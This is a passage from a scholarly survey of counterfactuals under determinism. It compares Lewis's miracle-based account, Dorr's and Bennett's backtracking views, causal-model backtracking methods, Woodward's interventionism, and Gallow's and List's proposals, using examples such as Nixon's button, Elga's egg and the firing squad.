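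Dorr considers what would happen without a small miracle. Suppose he was in his kitchen until noon yesterday, and consider what would have happened if he had begun driving to Princeton at noon. If history had stayed exactly the same until noon, he would have teleported into the car and would probably have crashed from surprise. A much larger miracle could also erase every record of the jump, including his memory of it. But then a video of the kitchen would show an empty room at 11:59:59, even though he was still standing there.

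A transition period shrinks the bump but doesn't remove it. Nixon's hand moves to the button in the normal way, but nothing earlier explains why the extra neurons fired. The four criteria favor a transition period only because making a large change all at once usually takes a large miracle, not because they penalize abruptness itself. This seems reasonable, since a few stray neurons affect everything else only through what Nixon does, whereas teleporting a driver makes his car crash.

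The right length for the run-in is harder to determine. If we ask what would have happened had Al Gore been president on 11 September 2001, and keep history the same until that morning, then George W. Bush has been in office since January and Gore takes over without an election or a resignation. Everyone remembers Bush's inauguration, and nothing explains why they now take orders from Gore. Bennett uses a similar example against theories that keep the past exactly fixed. Such theories imply that if Adlai Stevenson, who lost the 1952 election, had been president in February 1953, his obituaries would have called him Eisenhower's successor.

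The change can be much smaller if it comes earlier. Bush's official margin in Florida in November 2000 was 537 votes, so a different decision by one ballot designer might have been enough. Gore would then take office in the usual way, and the only abrupt change would be in the ballot designer's head. But the ten months between the election and 11 September 2001 would also be different, including who runs the intelligence agencies and what they tell the president, so the attacks might not happen. Someone who wants to know how Gore would have responded to the attacks needs them to happen, and the early branch point no longer guarantees that.

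Lewis's ranking rules out large miracles and then favors the latest small one. Bennett reports a case from the philosopher John Pollock that suggests this is too simple. A coat hung in a cloakroom from last night until noon today. Several people were near it, some last night and others this morning, and a tiny change in any one of their brains would have led that person to steal it. Because the ranking favors the later change, it implies that if the coat had been gone by noon, someone would have taken it this morning, even though a theft last night was just as likely.

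Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, describes a case where the ranking goes back too far. Suppose Nixon did press the button, and a thousand independent Soviet devices detected the signal and cut the cable. If none of them had activated, there would have been a holocaust. But stopping all the devices takes a thousand miracles, while one miracle in a single neuron could have kept Nixon from pressing the button. The ranking therefore selects a world where he never presses it, the devices have nothing to detect, and there is no holocaust. The problem disappears if we also suppose that the signal was sent, but Lewis meant his theory to handle the shorter supposition too.

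### Whether the transition makes the past depend on the present

The transition period creates a problem for Lewis. If the recent past would have been different had Nixon pressed the button, then some of the past depends counterfactually on the present. Lewis analyzes causation in terms of such dependence, so a definite, detailed dependence could look like backward causation. He hopes the transition might have gone in so many ways that no detailed claim about how it would have gone is true.

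Bennett answers that some of these claims are quite definite. If Stevenson had been president in February 1953, he would have won the election in November 1952. Other suppositions require a much earlier change. If Germany had had twice as many Jews in 1933, the difference would have to have begun many years before, because creating so many people at the last moment would take an enormous miracle.

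Bennett also suggests how Lewis could avoid backward causation. If Eisenhower had not been inaugurated, he might still have won the election and then died in December, leaving his vice president, Nixon, to take office. Lewis can therefore deny that the victory depended on the inauguration. But he can't maintain that the past does not depend on the present at all, which was how he had explained the common belief that the past is fixed and the future open.

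Pruss is more willing to accept backward counterfactuals, such as the claim that if Gore had been president in November 2001, he would have been president on Inauguration Day. He thinks this fits how people imagine such cases, which is by thinking of some earlier event that would have brought about the supposed one. Philosophers can also question the link between backward counterfactuals and backward causation. Broadbent's *A Reverse Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (2007) proposes that if a cause produces an effect, then without the effect the cause would not have occurred either. On this account, backward counterfactuals accompany ordinary causation, and no counterfactual is sufficient for causation by itself.

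### Could the miracle come afterward?

The four criteria make no reference to earlier or later. Lewis gets a fixed past and an open future from what he takes to be a fact about worlds like ours, that a small miracle is enough to leave actual history but rejoining it takes a huge one. An event leaves many separate traces, and he thinks that many combinations of them would each be enough, given the laws, to establish that it happened. He doesn't claim that this asymmetry holds in every possible world, since in a world with a single atom, rejoining would be as easy as leaving.

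Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that it often fails in our world too. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Suppose we take the state of the world at 8:05 and run the laws backward. The egg gives its heat back to the pan, while vibrations and sound waves converge on the egg, push it together and throw it up into the shell. This requires extraordinary coordination among the molecules. If we first shift a few molecules in the pan, they collide with their neighbors in the wrong way, the disturbance spreads, and the waves never form. As we go further back, the egg stays in the pan, cools and eventually rots.

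Run forward in time, this history has a puddle of rotten slime gradually turning into a fresh fried egg. Gretta never cracked it, although she remembers doing so and a neighbor has a video of it. These traces, like all the others, are false. A small miracle at 8:05 then moves the few molecules into place, after which everything matches the actual world exactly. The traces already exist by then, so creating them doesn't take a huge miracle. On Lewis's first two criteria, this world does about as well as one where a stray neuron makes Gretta put the egg back in the fridge. So he can no longer say that if she hadn't cracked the egg, there would have been no cooked egg at 8:05.

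Elga argues, without calculating which molecules to move, that some small change would work because the states that lead to an egg reassembling itself are rare and thinly scattered among the states that look the same. He expects this to hold for many irreversible processes whose parts interact strongly, such as milk mixing into coffee or a glass shattering.

Pruss accepts the example but suggests a reply. "Gretta doesn't crack the egg" could be true because she has no hands, the pan doesn't exist, or the egg was never whole. People who say it usually mean that she leaves a whole egg alone, so they aren't talking about Elga's world. Lewis could limit his theory to suppositions that a definite event occurs, such as Nixon pressing the button.

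Pruss doesn't think this saves the asymmetry. Suppose the event is the firing of the one neuron that makes Nixon press the button. Lewis's world keeps the actual past, and a miracle cuts the firing off from its normal causes. Pruss constructs the mirror image, which keeps the actual future. There, a miracle cuts the firing off from its normal effects, and the laws fix whatever past leads up to the firing. Pruss argues that blocking many effects need not be a bigger miracle than producing a single firing, because a firing also needs many earlier conditions, such as the right electrical charge, and Lewis's miracle breaks its connection with all of them. Counting broken connections to effects as worse than broken connections to causes would assume the direction of time that Lewis set out to explain.

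If the two miracles are about equal, the second criterion favors whichever world matches ours for longer. The universe probably has more future than past, so this criterion would favor the mirror-image world. Either way, Pruss considers it absurd for the truth of everyday counterfactuals to depend on how long the universe lasts.

He concedes that Lewis may be right about the button press, since a small change in Nixon's brain would lead to it and no equally small change afterward comes to mind. But he thinks this depends on which suppositions interest people. If the button were in a sealed container that nobody could open, there would be no obvious place for an earlier miracle. A sudden increase in air density above the button might press it, and a similar increase just afterward, with the laws run backward, might do equally well. People mostly ask about events that someone could have brought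 about, and these usually have a convenient place for a small earlier miracle.

One way to exclude both Elga's world and the mirror images is to consider only worlds that begin, as ours did, with low entropy (roughly, in a highly ordered state). Elga's world doesn't begin that way, because disorder spreads instead of shrinking as we trace events back from the altered pan. Pruss discusses an account of this kind by Douglas Kutach and replies that it assumes the asymmetry rather than explaining it.

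Lewis himself considered a version in which a counterfactual world matches ours exactly until a transition period shortly before the supposed event, differs no more than it must during the transition and the event, and obeys the laws afterward. He agreed that this works for ordinary suppositions about a particular time, but rejected it as a general theory because it can't handle suppositions like "if kangaroos had no tails" and because it rules out time travel by stipulation. Neither problem matters for a question about an egg, and the rule excludes worlds that match only the actual future. But it doesn't help with Gore or the coat, because "shortly before" doesn't specify when the transition should begin.

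## The view that the past would have been different

A theory that keeps the laws intact has to let the past vary, and under determinism the differences go all the way back. Bennett sees no problem with this. He thinks it plainly true that if the world is deterministic and a certain pebble had rolled when in fact it lay still, all of previous history would have had to be different. People readily make smaller claims of this kind, such as that if a die had landed on six, it would have to have left the thrower's hand differently. They don't mean that the landing influenced the throw.

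The theory is also simpler than Lewis's. Lewis ranks worlds first by how well they avoid big miracles, then by exact match with ours, then by how well they avoid small miracles, and last by approximate similarity. Bennett points out that we could merge the two criteria about miracles into one, and the two about matching into another. The closest world would then be the one most similar to ours overall among those without miracles.

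### Frank and the glass of water

Dorr argues directly that the laws would have held. In Dorr's example, Frank has spent his career defending what are in fact the true laws of nature, and there is no glass of water on the lectern. If a glass could only have got there through a miracle, then had someone put one there, at least one of those laws would have been false and Frank would have spent his career defending a mistake.

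This sounds absurd, and it also affects decisions. According to causal decision theory, people should reject an option when they estimate that things would be better, in the respects they care about, if they chose another. A friend who wants Frank to be right and is confident that the lectern will stay empty would have a reason not to fetch the water.

A defender of miracles could reply that Frank would still have been almost right, since his theory would have failed only in a few neurons on one occasion. Likewise, if Frank had defended an exact description of every particle in the early universe, the glass of water would have made him wrong on Dorr's view. Gallow argues that giving up either the laws or the initial conditions makes trouble for theories that rely on counterfactuals. The two cases aren't quite equal, though, because people propose laws meant to hold without exception, but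 nobody has a view about the position of every particle in the early universe.

### Histories that differ only microscopically

People often rely on the past when they reason about what would have happened. One of Dorr's examples is the claim that if John had skipped breakfast today, it would have been the first time in months. This claim depends on John having eaten breakfast regularly for months, but not on the exact position of every molecule during that time. Dorr therefore proposes that we hold history fixed only approximately. In typical cases, Dorr says, history would have been different all the way back, but only very slightly until shortly before the event.

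Lewis doubted that such histories exist, because small differences have so many opportunities to cause larger ones. Dorr answers with some general features of deterministic physics. Let $\Phi(x,p)$ be the state that the laws produce from state $p$ after a time $x$, and let $d$ measure the distance between two states. If $\Phi$ and $d$ are continuous, then for any state $p$, any length of time $t$ and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, every state $p'$ close enough to $p$ satisfies

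$$d\big(\Phi(x,p'), \Phi(x,p)\big) < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } 0 \le x \le t.$$

For any length of time and any margin, however small, a history that starts close enough to ours will stay within that margin of ours for the whole time.

Continuity alone isn't enough to put Nixon's finger on the button, because the difference between the two histories has to become large by the end. The growth that worried Lewis helps here, since a difference that grows quickly must have been much smaller shortly before. Suppose that differences double every second and that the finger has to be a millimeter lower at noon. The two histories then differ by about a thousandth of a millimeter ten seconds before noon, and by less than a millionth of the width of an atomic nucleus a minute before noon.

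Some small changes grow toward the past instead, such as displacing the molecules under Elga's egg. But Dorr only needs some lawful history that stays close to ours for long enough and then contains the event.

A guiding assumption of statistical mechanics gives a reason to expect that some lawful histories match our visible past and then diverge from it. A macrostate describes the world at the level of temperatures, pressures and visible objects. The assumption is that once we know the complete macrostate at one time, knowing earlier macrostates barely helps us predict later ones. Suppose that, given the macrostate at 11:59, Nixon has a one in ten thousand chance of pressing the button at noon. The chance should be about the same among the microscopic arrangements that also have our visible past. Some lawful histories would then look exactly like ours until 11:59 and include the button press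 at noon. This argument is less secure for events that were extremely improbable a minute earlier, because the assumption holds only approximately.

Some suppositions require history to depart from its actual course well before the supposed event. Dorr mentions the claim that if Halley's Comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon, the United States would be without leaders. When he gave the example in 2014, the comet was farther from the Sun than Neptune. If it had hit the city without violating the laws of nature, it would have been visibly different for years, and astronomers would probably have seen it coming. Whether the leaders would have died depends on how much warning we suppose they had.

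If Nixon had pressed the button, the exact state of the early universe would have been different, even if only microscopically. On the principle that an event causes whatever would not have occurred without it, Nixon's restraint would be a cause of events billions of years ago. According to Dorr, someone who wants to keep the principle and avoid this result needs history to stay exactly the same right up to the event, which brings back the driver who teleports from his kitchen into his car. Lewis's transition period avoids the teleporting but makes some of the past depend on the present, so Lewis can't easily use the principle against Dorr.

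### Reasoning in both directions from one moment

Bennett developed an earlier version of the view in 1984. To evaluate "if $P$ had been true at time $T$, $Q$ would have been true", he considers the worlds that are closest to ours at $T$ among those that obey our laws and in which $P$ is true at $T$. He follows each of them forward and backward in time according to the laws. The conditional is true if $Q$ holds in all of these worlds.

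One supposition can support claims about both earlier and later times. If Stevenson had been president in 1953, he would have won the 1952 election, and perhaps the Vietnam War would not have escalated in the 1960s. Lewis treats backward reasoning as a special case, while Bennett evaluates both claims using the same possible worlds.

Bennett's rule allows information about other times only if it follows from the state at $T$ and the laws. That seems too strict. We say that if Smith had told the police everything today, he would have had his revenge for what Jones did to him yesterday, and we rely on memory for what Jones did. Bennett answers that what Jones did left traces that still exist today. Anyone who works backward from those traces will conclude that Jones wronged Smith, so people can safely assume it unless they see a reason for doubt.

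Bennett amended his account to handle chance events. Suppose someone bets on heads and wins, and nothing before the toss determined how the coin would land. If she had bet on tails, she would have lost. Everyone Bennett asked was inclined to agree. But in some of the worlds that were closest to ours when she placed the bet, the coin lands on tails. He therefore allows $Q$ to combine two parts, one true in all the closest worlds and one true in some of them and in the actual world. Here the first part is that she bet on tails, and the second is that the coin landed on heads.

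Bennett leaves open what makes two worlds close at $T$. In a 2011 note he calls the theory "certainly false" and refers readers to his later book for the reason, though he still stands by most of the paper. Elga's egg example suggests one serious problem. Suppose we take the world at noon, move Nixon's finger onto the button, change as little else as possible and run the laws backward. The change could easily disrupt the coordination among molecules that a normal past requires. The traces of Jones's wrong would then be false, like the neighbor's video of an egg that Gretta never cracked. Dorr's proposal is safer because it requires the past to look like ours, rather than relying on a slightly altered present to produce such a past.

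### Keeping the equations and changing the chance variables

von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give a precise version of this reasoning for structural causal models. Write $u$ for the actual values of the chance variables, which stand for everything that the model leaves unexplained. An intervention keeps $u$ and replaces an equation. Backtracking keeps every equation and lets the chance variables take new values $u^*$.

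Many different values of $u^*$ may make the supposition true, so the model needs a way to weigh them. For this they introduce a backtracking conditional, $P_B(u^* \mid u)$, which gives the probability of each set of new values in light of the old ones. Together with the ordinary probability $P(u)$, it gives

$$P_B(u^*, u) = P(u)\,P_B(u^* \mid u).$$

We first keep only the pairs where $u$ produces what we observed and $u^*$ produces what we are supposing. We then add up the probabilities for each $u^*$. Finally, we put the new values through the unchanged equations to get the answer.

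Their main example has three equations:

$$X := U_X, \qquad Y := X + U_Y, \qquad Z := X + Y + U_Z.$$

They leave the variables abstract, but we can let $X$ be rainfall, $Y$ the height of a river and $Z$ the water in a cellar, all measured relative to their averages. Then $U_Y$ is melting snow, which also raises the river, and $U_Z$ is whatever else affects the cellar, such as a pump. Suppose we observe $X=1$, $Y=2$ and $Z=2$. The equations give $U_X=1$, $U_Y=1$ and $U_Z=-1$. What would have happened if the river had stood at 3?

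To intervene, we replace the river's equation with $Y^*=3$, as if someone had opened a sluice upstream. The rainfall is still 1, so the cellar has $1+3-1=3$.

Under backtracking, the river's equation still holds, so rain and snowmelt have to add up to 3 instead of 2. The extra unit could come from snowmelt, from rain or from both. If it all comes from snowmelt, the rainfall is still 1 and the cellar again has 3. If it all comes from rain, the rainfall is 2 and the cellar has $2+3-1=4$, because rain also gets into the cellar directly.

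von Kügelgen and colleagues let each new value follow a normal distribution around the old one, with variances $\sigma_X^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$. A larger variance means that a variable could more easily have been different. With $r = \sigma_X^2/\sigma_Y^2$, the expected values are

$$X^* = 1 + \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad Z^* = 3 + \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

So the extra unit is split between rain and snow in proportion to their variances.

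| How we read "if the river had stood at 3" | Expected rainfall | Expected water in the cellar |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention on the river | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking, only the snow can vary | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking, rain and snow vary equally | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Backtracking, only the rain can vary | 2 | 4 |
| Backtracking, actual values ignored | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The last row uses $P_B(u^* \mid u) = P(u^*)$, with every chance variable following a standard normal distribution. This discards all information about the actual day, including whatever kept the cellar drier than usual, and gives the same result as observing a river at 3. Backtracking therefore includes ordinary conditioning as an extreme case, but it can also take account of what actually happened.

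The two methods can also give opposite answers. In a well-known example, a court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. If an intervention had stopped the first rifleman from shooting, the prisoner would still have died, because the court would still have given the order and the second rifleman would still have shot. With backtracking, the prisoner would have lived. Under the equations, either everyone acts or nobody does, so if the first rifleman had not shot, the court can't have given the order.

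This result depends on how much the model includes. Suppose we add a variable for whether the first rifleman's rifle jams, which has probability 0.001, and the court's order had a 0.1 probability of being different. The first rifleman then fails to shoot with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.1009$. Given that he didn't shoot, the prisoner survives with probability $0.1/0.1009$, or about 99%. If jams were common and court orders almost never varied, the prisoner would probably have died, as he does with an intervention.

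Some suppositions have no backtracking answer. When the first rifleman shoots if and only if the captain signals, no values of the chance variables produce a shot without a signal. For such cases, von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a combined model in which each variable has a switch that can turn off its usual equation. Interventions and backtracking are then two settings of the same model.

### Backtracking with images

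Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, made this practical for data as complex as photographs. They learn each equation with a neural network and assume that it can be inverted, so they can calculate the chance variables from the observed data. A simplified version of their method finds only the most likely counterfactual, by minimizing

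$$\sum_i w_i \lVert u'_i - u_i \rVert^2$$

over all new values $u'$ that make the supposition true. The weights $w_i$ say how reluctant each chance variable is to change. A fuller version draws samples from the whole range of possible answers.

One test of backtracking used images of handwritten digits in which the thickness of the strokes influences their brightness. To show what a digit would have looked like if it had been brighter, backtracking made the strokes thicker as well. An intervention changed only the brightness and produced bright, thin digits unlike those in the data. Both methods gave the same answer for thicker strokes, because thickness has no causes in the model except its own chance variable, which leaves backtracking nothing else upstream to change.

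The method needs a correct causal graph of which variables influence which. Reversing the arrow between thickness and brightness made the answers about thickness vary with the choice of distance measure, which doesn't happen with the correct graph. The user also has to supply the graph and the weights, because the method doesn't learn them from data. The digits show clearly how the two kinds of counterfactual differ, but they aren't evidence of which kind people mean when they ask what would have happened.

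### Whether backtracking hides what an act caused

The main objection is that backtracking can change facts that the supposed event doesn't influence. In the crude barometer from the first section, air pressure determines both the needle and the storm. On a stormy day, an intervention that sets the needle to "high" leaves the storm as it was. With backtracking, if the needle had read "high", the pressure must have been high, so there would have been no storm. Anyone who judges causes by what would have happened without them will then conclude that the needle caused the storm.

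von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a general result that supports the objection. Two models have the same backtracking counterfactuals whenever they produce the same values from the same chance variables. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ always both equal $U$. This is so if $X$ causes $Y$, if $Y$ causes $X$, or if $U$ causes both. Interventions distinguish the three cases, and backtracking can't.

They reply that the two methods suit different questions. Someone who was refused a loan may want to know what to change, and the answer should be an intervention that allows for further effects, such as the effect of a higher income on savings. If she wants to know why the bank refused her, it makes more sense to ask what would probably have been different about her if it had said yes. They cite experiments by Gerstenberg and colleagues that fit this distinction. People backtracked more often when the experimenters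 asked about the causes of a supposed event, and mostly didn't when asked about its effects. This is a good defense of backtracking as a way to diagnose causes, but it implies that someone who wants to know what an act caused should use another method.

In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) show that a single definition of causation can allow either kind of reasoning. On their definition, $A$ is a cause of $B$ if both are true and there is some true condition $C$ such that, if $A$ had been false and $C$ still true, $B$ would have been false. $A$ must also contain nothing unnecessary. The definition works with any theory of counterfactuals, and with suitable limits on $C$ it agrees with the standard definition for structural causal models.

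They apply it to a case from Lewis. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without backtracking, Suzy's throw is a cause, because if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without her throw. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. But if Suzy also doesn't throw in the closest world where Billy doesn't, the bottle survives there, and Billy's throw becomes a cause of the breakage.

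Halpern and Pass can remove this result by including the actual values of the chance variables in $C$, so that Suzy still throws when Billy doesn't. Every permitted $C$ has to include those values, because the definition requires only that some suitable $C$ exist, and a user could restore the backtracking by choosing one that leaves them out. Halpern and Pass can also allow partial backtracking by fixing some earlier events and leaving others free. But the definition doesn't specify which events to fix, so a user who wants to know the effect of Billy's throw has to decide beforehand that Suzy's throw stays the same.

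Dorr's view suggests a different reply, which is to let the past change but require it to match actual history until shortly before the event. A real needle can stick because of a tiny fault in the mechanism that begins a moment before anyone reads the dial, whereas different air pressure would require visibly different weather for hours or days beforehand. Under this requirement, the needle sticks, the pressure stays low and the storm still comes. Weights based on how often each thing varies could give the opposite answer, since pressure changes every day and needles rarely stick.

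The preference for a late departure has its own problem, which Lewis's theory shares. It implies that if someone had stolen Pollock's coat from the cloakroom, they would have done so this morning rather than last night.

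## The view that interventions need neither

Lewis and Dorr disagree about which history to imagine, but both look for a complete history that contains the supposed event. The philosopher James Woodward starts from experiments instead. Someone who pushes a barometer's needle to "high" breaks no law of nature and needs no unusual past, but can still find out whether the needle affects the storm. On Woodward's account, $X$ causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$.

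### Woodward's definition of an intervention

Let $I$ be whatever changes $X$, such as a hand on the needle. In a drug trial, $I$ could be the coin toss that decides who gets the drug, with $X$ for taking it and $Y$ for recovering. $I$ is an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$ if it meets four conditions:

1. $I$ alone fixes the value of $X$. The patient's symptoms and the doctor's opinion, which usually decide who takes the drug, have no say.
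2. $I$ does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. If patients recover because the pill raises their hopes, the trial fails this condition.
3. Nothing that causes $I$ affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. This excludes a doctor who picks the fittest patients, because fitness also helps them recover.
4. $I$ leaves the other causes of $Y$ unchanged, except those on the route from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$. The patients who take the drug can't also get a quieter ward.

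The definition uses the word "cause" throughout, so it can't explain causation in non-causal terms. But it never mentions whether $X$ causes $Y$. For example, an experimenter can know that a coin toss has no direct effect on anyone's health without knowing whether the drug works.

The definition doesn't solve the determinism puzzle by itself. Suppose the coin came up tails and we ask what would have happened had it come up heads. If determinism is true, the past had already settled the toss, so we now have to explain how $I$, rather than $X$, could have been different. But the definition allows $I$ to have any origin as long as the four conditions hold. It could come from a stray neuron firing in the hand's owner or from a slightly different arrangement of molecules in the distant past.

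### Whether a miracle would do the same job

If the origin of a change doesn't matter, we could always use a miracle and drop the definition of an intervention. Woodward discusses two proposals of this kind in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*. Alexander Reutlinger suggests that $X$ causes $Y$ if $Y$ changes when a miracle sets $X$ to different values. This avoids having to say in what sense an intervention on $X$ must be possible. Luke Glynn wants to keep structural equations but thinks Woodward's reliance on causal notions is circular. He argues that causal models work just as well with Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which relies on similarity between worlds rather than on causal notions.

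Woodward replies that without causal information, it is unclear where to put the miracle. Pruss's case of the thousand Soviet devices that cut Nixon's cable supports him. Lewis's ranking puts the miracle in Nixon's brain, so the devices have no signal to detect. Woodward's second condition excludes that miracle because it prevents the war by stopping the signal, a route that bypasses the devices. An intervention has to disable the devices themselves, so the signal gets through and the war follows, which is the correct result.

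Glynn may have an answer. In *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, Holguín and Teitel (2024) cite him for arguments against significantly changing the past before the supposed event. If Nixon has to press the button as he actually did, the miracles must happen in the devices, and the two accounts agree. But the resulting history has more abrupt changes than Lewis wanted.

Woodward adds that the accounts also disagree about causes that nobody could manipulate, and doubts that Lewis's framework can describe all the routes by which one variable affects another. The circularity that Glynn objects to matters most to someone who wants to say what causation is, and matters little if they already know most of a system's causal structure and only want to work out the effect of one change.

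### Betting on a miracle

Gallow tries to avoid choosing between a miracle and a different past. He gives up only one of the four claims in the determinism puzzle, Closure, which concerns what other truths jointly entail.

One reason to keep the other three comes from causal decision theory. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens, and someone offers you a choice of two bets.

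| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet $a$ | \$10 | \$0 |
| Bet $b$ | \$1 | \$11 |

It seems obvious that you should take $a$. But suppose that choosing differently would always have required a miracle. If you take $a$ and collect \$10, $b$ would have paid \$11. If you take $b$ and collect \$1, $a$ would have paid nothing. $b$ is better in both cases, so causal decision theory recommends betting on a miracle you are certain won't happen. Anyone who thinks the past would have been different if you had chosen differently faces the same problem when "no miracle" is replaced with "the initial conditions were $c$", where $c$ describes how the universe actually began.

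Gallow evaluates the choice with a causal model instead. Let $A = 1$ if you take $a$ and 0 if you take $b$, let $M = 1$ if there is a miracle, and let $W$ be your winnings in dollars:

$$W := 10A(1-M) + 11(1-A)M + (1-A)(1-M).$$

In the actual case, $A = 1$ and $M = 0$, so you win \$10. To find out what $b$ would have paid, we set $A = 0$ and leave $M$ at 0 because your choice doesn't influence it. This gives $W = 1$, so bet $a$ is better by \$9.

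### Gallow's test for a correct equation

Anyone can write down a model in which cutting one's toenails decides an election, so Gallow needs a test for whether a model is correct. For a single equation, the test has three conditions:

- *Distinctness*: the variables don't overlap. At the very least, every combination of their values must be possible.
- *Stability*: the equation stays true however we vary the variables on its right-hand side, in all the possible worlds that aren't too different from ours at the time in question.
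- *Independence*: the variables on the right-hand side don't influence one another. One variable influences another only if, across those nearby worlds, the value of the first always determines the value of the second, and different values of the first can give different results.

The bet passes the stability condition as long as the betting arrangement stays the same in the nearby worlds. The important question is whether $A$ influences $M$. Gallow argues that it doesn't, whether we reach the nearby worlds through a miracle, as Lewis does, or through a slightly different past, as Dorr does.

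| Nearby worlds | Your bet | Miracle? | Initial conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's | $a$, as in reality | No in the actual world, yes in the others | Same |
| Lewis's | $b$ | Yes | Same |
| Dorr's | $a$, as in reality | No | Same in the actual world, different in the others |
| Dorr's | $b$ | No | Different |

With Lewis's worlds, taking $a$ is compatible both with a miracle and with no miracle, so your choice doesn't determine whether there is one. With Dorr's worlds, there is never a miracle, whatever you choose. The same reasoning, with Lewis's and Dorr's worlds swapped, shows that your choice doesn't influence the initial conditions. "There would have been no miracle" and "the initial conditions would have been the same" are therefore both true.

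The argument requires that the nearby worlds where you take $a$ include some besides the actual one. Gallow defends this with a historical example. If Jesus had never been born, the Defenestration of Prague, a violent episode in a religious dispute in 1618, would not have happened. But his birth didn't guarantee it. If he had been born with a cleft palate, the next sixteen centuries might have gone differently. To see that a cause didn't guarantee an event, we have to consider other ways the cause could have happened, even when both actually happened.

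The distinctness condition explains why the two counterfactuals don't combine. Let $C = 1$ if the initial conditions are $c$. Since the laws and the initial conditions entail that you take $a$, no possible world has $M = 0$, $C = 1$ and $A = 0$. The three variables therefore can't appear in the same model, and the theory doesn't determine whether the laws and the initial conditions would *both* have been the same. Gallow requires distinctness for a separate reason. If a die lands on 5, it lands both high and odd. A model that treated these as independent facts would imply that if the die hadn't landed high, it would still have landed odd, which seems false.

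Gallow thinks it would be unclear what you should do if you had to bet on "no miracle and the same initial conditions". He isn't convinced that the conjunction is beyond your control just because each part is. For example, someone who decides not to flip a coin couldn't have ensured that it landed heads, and couldn't have ensured tails, but she could have ensured that it landed on one or the other by flipping it.

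### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), argues that whether Gallow's model is correct depends on the question in dispute. If every nearby world where you take $b$ contains a miracle, your choice seems to influence whether one occurs. Gallow avoids this only by also counting as nearby some worlds where you take $a$ and a miracle occurs. But the actual world is surely more like itself than any world with a miracle is, so "not too different" can't mean similar in the ordinary sense. Schwarz also asks what happens if we describe the act so precisely that it can't be done in relevantly different ways. Gallow replied in the comments that other things in the world could still vary, and Schwarz asked for an independent reason to let them vary.

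The argument gives the same result with Lewis's worlds as with Dorr's, so it doesn't favor Lewis over Dorr. But it depends on a rule for counting worlds that neither has to accept. The example from Prague supports the rule for causes that might have had quite different effects, but it is less clear that the rule applies to whether the laws of nature hold.

Another of Schwarz's objections is a counterexample to the published test. Suppose the laws contain a constant that could have either of two values. Let $L = 1$ if laws of this form hold without exception, whatever the value of the constant. You decline to bet that some past disaster never happened. Given our initial conditions and the actual constant, the disaster happened and you declined. Given the same initial conditions and the other constant, there was no disaster and you accept. Let $B = 1$ if you accept and $W = 1$ if you win. Because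 $L$ leaves the constant open, every combination of $L$, $C$ and $B$ is possible, and the equation

$$W := L \cdot C \cdot B$$

passes the test. Keeping $L = C = 1$ and setting $B = 1$ gives $W = 1$. So if you had bet that the disaster never happened, it would never have happened.

Gallow conceded that a simplification in the paper had caused the problem. His earlier 2016 theory also requires the equation to pass the test from the standpoint of the worlds we reach by varying its right-hand side, and this equation fails there. Schwarz found the requirement strange, because a world with a miracle may well have a different causal structure from ours.

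Schwarz also asks why you could be required to take each of two bets but not both at once. If you should accept \$1 for "no miracle" and \$1 for "the same initial conditions", you should presumably accept a deal that pays out on each separately. Gallow compares this with a coin flip, where it can be reasonable to pay 50 cents for a bet that pays \$1 if the coin doesn't land heads, or for one that pays \$1 if it doesn't land tails, but not for one that pays \$1 only if it lands neither. The comparison doesn't quite answer the objection, because a bet on the conjunction is different from the two bets taken together. Someone who buys both coin bets pays \$1 and is certain to get \$1 back, so buying both is as reasonable as buying either one.

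Gallow hopes that researchers will develop models that can include overlapping variables. Schwarz points out that such a model would have to specify what happens to $M$ and $C$ when we set $A = 0$. The result could be a miracle, different initial conditions or an impossible combination of values, and Gallow's theory was meant to avoid all three.

### Choices that are open at a higher level

People mostly use counterfactuals in everyday life and in special sciences such as psychology and economics. Without giving up any principle of reasoning, Christian List's *Special-science counterfactuals* proposes that the world may be indeterministic at the higher level these sciences describe, even if it is deterministic at the level of physics. A person's earlier thoughts and circumstances, as psychology describes them, could then leave two choices open. If she had made the other choice, no law would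 have been broken and the past, described at that level, would have been the same.

A toy world shows how one level can be deterministic while another is not. Suppose its complete physical state is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Its only law is that the number doubles at each step and any whole part is dropped. A coarser science can distinguish only "low" states, below 0.5, from "high" states, at 0.5 or above.

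| Starting number | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Coarse history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | low, low, high, high, **low** |
| 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.52 | low, low, high, high, **high** |

Each number fixes the next, yet after "low, low, high, high" the coarser science has to allow for either result.

The physical histories still differ from the start, by 0.02. In physical terms, this is Dorr's view, in which the past differs too slightly for anyone to notice. List adds an argument that most counterfactuals aren't about the past in that much detail, so a psychologist or economist can ignore the difference. The proposal does not help with a bet on the exact initial conditions of the universe, or when the higher-level past already settles what happens, as it does for a boulder halfway down a slope. List claims only that it works for many special-science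 counterfactuals.

### Whether there is one right answer

Unlike everyone discussed so far, Holguín and Teitel think there is no general rule about what stays fixed in a counterfactual. They argue that when we use ordinary counterfactuals, we regularly ignore the laws, the past or both, depending on the conversation.

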